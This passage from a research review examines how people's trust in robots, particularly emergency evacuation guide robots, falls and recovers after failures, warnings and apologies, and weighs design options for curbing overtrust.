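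| What the video showed | Change if the robot then stopped | Change if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

A failed grip lowered confidence in the robot by more than twice as much as a clean success raised it. But when the robot recovered and finished the job, people rated it about as highly as if it had never failed. After two more videos of the robot succeeding, 95% of all participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence, although those who had seen an uncorrected failure remained slightly less confident. Confidence therefore fell quickly but recovered quickly too, without any apology.

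People lost little trust in the robot when it moved smoothly but did the wrong thing. With the thermos, 42% thought it had succeeded. The differences between types of failure narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests, so the result needs replication. If it holds up, evacuees might lose less trust in a guide robot that drives smoothly to the wrong place because its map is outdated than in one that bumps into a chair on the way to a good exit.

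In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues tested 154 people with an interactive story about a home robot and six people with a physical robot. Errors damaged trust most when they came early and had severe consequences. A wrong turn on the way to a meeting room comes early, but it delays a person by only a minute.

The best evidence that trust sometimes lags behind a decline in a system's performance comes from a review, *Dual Pathways for Human-Machine Trust Calibration* (Huang and Li, 2023). It describes an experiment in which people with high expectations of an automated system adjusted their trust well when the system improved but poorly when it got worse. People who assume that anything labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" must be excellent could also be poor at adjusting their trust when the robot gets worse.

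### Warnings compared with reassurances

A robot's warning might lower trust only slightly, even if its failures lower trust a lot, because people have no evidence of the problem beyond the warning itself. To test this, researchers would have to compare trust dampening with trust repair in the same task. Huang and Li found that most earlier work studied only one of the two.

de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, treat the two as counterparts. In their account, a robot predicts whether it is about to disappoint its partner, which leads to one of four outcomes:

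- If the robot expects to fail and does, it has already lowered the partner's expectations and can refer back to its warning.
- If it expects to fail but succeeds, it has run itself down needlessly. One such false alarm may usefully make the partner more attentive, but repeated ones could reduce trust.
- If it fails without expecting to, it has to repair trust afterwards. The theory suggests that this may be the most common case.
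- If it neither expects to fail nor fails, it needs to do nothing special.

The results accumulate as "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that affects how each partner interprets the other's later behaviour. A robot with plenty of goodwill can make a mistake without losing much trust. de Visser and colleagues list six ways to dampen trust, such as admitting low confidence or asking for help, and 15 ways to repair it. One of the repair methods is to delay an apology until the robot next approaches a situation like the one in which it failed, which is similar to the timing of the late apologies that worked in the simulated office fire.

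De Visser and colleagues' theory concerns long-term teams and offers predictions rather than results. They expect dampening, or lowering people's expectations of a robot, to make trust more resilient, so that the partnership survives a later error. In an evacuation, however, people need to stop following a guide robot that has lost its way. If the theory is right, a warning such as "I may make mistakes today" could lead them to forgive a wrong turn and keep following. Office workers who have had a year of pleasant dealings with the robot might be especially forgiving.

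*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes a simple rule. The robot compares its actual chance of success with the person's estimate, then dampens the person's trust if the estimate is too high and repairs it if the estimate is too low. The robot would need to know both figures, and a robot with an undetected map error would overestimate its own chance of success.

A few experiments have both lowered and raised trust. In Jelínek and Fischer (2023), *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, 24 people played a collaborative game with a robot that first damaged their trust and then repaired it, and both steps had significant effects. But the robot lowered trust by violating it rather than by warning people.

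*CRiDiT* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a testbed that follows a person's trust step by step and responds to both overtrust and undertrust. A cue that appeared throughout made little difference either way. Trust changed at five of the 26 steps where people trusted the system too much and at 12 of the 38 where they trusted it too little. High trust may be harder to change, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the system's explanations also backfired, raising trust at three of the four steps where it was already too high.

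Admitting a fault can have the same effect. In Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people assembled puzzles with a robot that failed three times. One version of the robot ignored its failures. Another said, "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. A third named the exact fault, apologised and, if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, corrected the mistake.

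People rated both of the robots that spoke up more highly than the silent one. The rating of the robot that made a vague admission is more interesting because that robot corrected nothing. It did apologise, though, so the admission may not fully explain its higher rating. Participants could also see most of the failures themselves, so the robot often told them something they already knew. A fault announcement may work differently when it reveals a problem that nobody has noticed. *CRiDiT* offers a similar explanation for why some corrections lowered trust.

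A fair comparison would need messages of equal strength and people who start from the same level of trust. Suppose a warning is four times as likely to come from a faulty robot as from a working one, and a reassurance is four times as likely to come from a working one. By Bayes' rule, someone who gives the robot a 50% chance of being right should move to 20% after the warning or 80% after the reassurance. Someone who starts at 90% should move less, to 69% or 97%.

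Even after a fairly strong warning, people who begin with high trust should therefore still think the robot is probably right. Researchers would have evidence of a real asymmetry if people who started at 50% rose to 80% after the reassurance but fell only to, say, 35% after the warning.

### Following a robot after losing trust in it

The clearest example of people obeying a robot they distrust comes from a non-emergency experiment by Salem and colleagues, described in *Overtrusting robots*. The robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, including some to damage property or reveal private information. Participants considered the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but were just as willing to do what it asked. Similarly, operators in the slalom experiment who had received more warnings trusted the robot less but let it drive more.

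Evacuation experiments conflict on whether trust is harder to lower than to build. In the simulated office, a detour reduced the share of people who followed the robot from 71% to 24%, and in the survival maze, half of the people stopped relying on a robot that had failed once. But in the staged fire, all 13 people who had seen a similar detour still followed the robot.

People in the staged fire may never have lost much trust in the robot they followed, since it did eventually find the meeting room, and Violette's participants readily forgave failures that ended in success. However, the robot in the simulated office also found its meeting room, and there the detour put most people off. Something about being in the corridor with the robot may have made the difference, and researchers have suggested several possible explanations.

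Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger may strengthen overtrust, perhaps because following the robot lets people share responsibility for a bad outcome. Huang and Li cite an experiment in which time pressure made people more likely to seek a robot's help despite its earlier errors. In the maze experiments, however, use of the robot dropped more when survival was at stake than when money was, although the robot's appearance also changed. People in the staged fire followed the robot whether or not they thought the emergency was real, so fear alone can't explain their behaviour.

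A robot's physical presence can make people more likely to obey it. In an experiment that Huang and Li describe, 12 of 22 people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to. Only two or three did so when the robot communicated by video link. This effect could explain much of the gap between the simulations and the staged fire, but it does not always appear. Rossi and colleagues cite a six-week study in which people trusted a physical robot no more than a version of it on a tablet.

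*Overtrusting robots* mentions an experiment in which a very humanlike robot persuaded people to break rules. In the virtual shooting experiment at Merced, people were more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. Both results suggest that a robot's appearance can affect whether people obey it, but neither shows how much the lights and the "Emergency Guide Robot" sign contributed to people's obedience in the staged fire.

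People may keep following a robot that has made a mistake because they see no obvious alternative. The crowd simulation tested this most directly. A mistake seemed to deter more people from following the robot when they could follow a crowd instead, though the difference may have been due to chance. In the staged fire, few people noticed the exit sign. The sign in the simulated office was clearly visible, which might explain why so many people there abandoned the robot.

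More than one of these explanations could be true, and the two settings differed in all four respects. Researchers could test each explanation separately by recreating the staged fire on a screen, with the same robot, corridor and smoke, and then changing one feature at a time. Making the exit sign in the physical corridor hard to miss would be a good first test, because building managers could use the result immediately.

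### Lowering trust without a warning

If people ignore warnings, designers could try to prevent excessive trust from forming. *Overtrusting robots* calls for education that helps people recognise when they rely on a machine too much. Huang and Li report that people sometimes think less of a robot's abilities after meeting one, but that contact can also make them like it more and watch it less carefully. Introducing staff to the guide robot could therefore either lower their opinion of its abilities or make them less watchful.

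Drills that include failures look more promising. Ullrich and colleagues discuss programming machines to fail harmlessly at regular intervals, so that users never have an unbroken run of good experiences. Their example is a coffee machine that pours too much water about every third time. They recognise that this would annoy customers and damage the maker's reputation, but planned failures are better suited to fire drills than to everyday use. The robot could sometimes lead staff to a locked door, so that they have to find another way out.

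People in the staged fire followed the robot even after seeing it fail, so showing staff a failure during a drill may not be enough. The drill would also have to let them practice leaving the robot. Huang and Li describe research on computer advice in which people relied less on the computer when they had to make their own decision first. Staff in a drill could similarly choose an exit before the robot points to one. This step would waste time in a real fire, but by then staff would already have an alternative in mind.

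Ullrich and colleagues also suggest small imperfections, such as faulty grammar, to remind people of a machine's limits, though they note that such quirks can make a machine more likeable. Such imperfections seem a poor idea for a guide robot, which has to give clear directions to frightened people.

Removing humanlike features and signs of authority would be simpler. In the *Almost Human* experiments, people received gradually worsening advice from a computer, an animated character or a human. Trust was more resilient when the adviser was more humanlike. A plain robot should therefore lose trust faster once it starts making mistakes, but fewer people might follow it when it is right.

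Designers can also limit how long a failing robot guides people. Naderi and colleagues found that people became less willing to give a building-site robot more work after as few as two errors. They recommend that a robot switch to a safer mode, or ask a human to confirm its decisions, after a set number of errors. A guide robot could stop guiding people the second time it loses track of its position for no known reason. This would protect people who would have ignored a warning, but the robot must still detect its own errors.

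One proposal is to have robots stay out of the way. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, 56 people escaped from a virtual hotel through a corridor 2.2 metres wide, where they met four robots. Participants preferred robots that pulled over to the wall or into a niche (average rank 1.29 out of four), followed by robots that moved along the wall with the evacuees (2.25) and robots that froze (2.91). They ranked robots that took the shortest route down the middle of the corridor last (3.55).

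A robot that moves into a niche can't lead anyone to a bad exit, but one that drives towards an exit to avoid damage might attract followers even if nobody designed it as a guide. The experiment could not measure what people lose without guidance, because participants had learned the hotel's layout beforehand and none of the robots gave directions.

### When people abandon a robot that is right

Lowering trust in a robot could lead people to ignore good directions. Huang and Li cite research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake. Violette's participants regained their confidence after watching two successes, but someone who leaves a guide robot during a fire won't see whether it was right. People don't always trust guide robots too much at first, since few followed the robot in the evacuation trial that Wagner cites.

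General distrust could do harm in the earlier two-exit example, where 900 of 1,000 people chose a passable exit if they all followed the robot and 700 did if they all took the exit they knew. If training or a less impressive design led half of them to ignore the robot whatever it did, the number would fall to 800. Mostly accurate warnings raised the number from 900 to about 942, because people stopped following the robot mainly when it was wrong.

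In a building with a marked exit that is passable 95% of the time, the same general distrust would help, raising the number from 900 to 925. A plainer robot, or none, therefore makes most sense where exits are obvious and usually safe. In a large building full of visitors who don't know the way out, lowering everyone's trust in a mostly reliable robot would probably do more harm than the faults this was meant to guard against.
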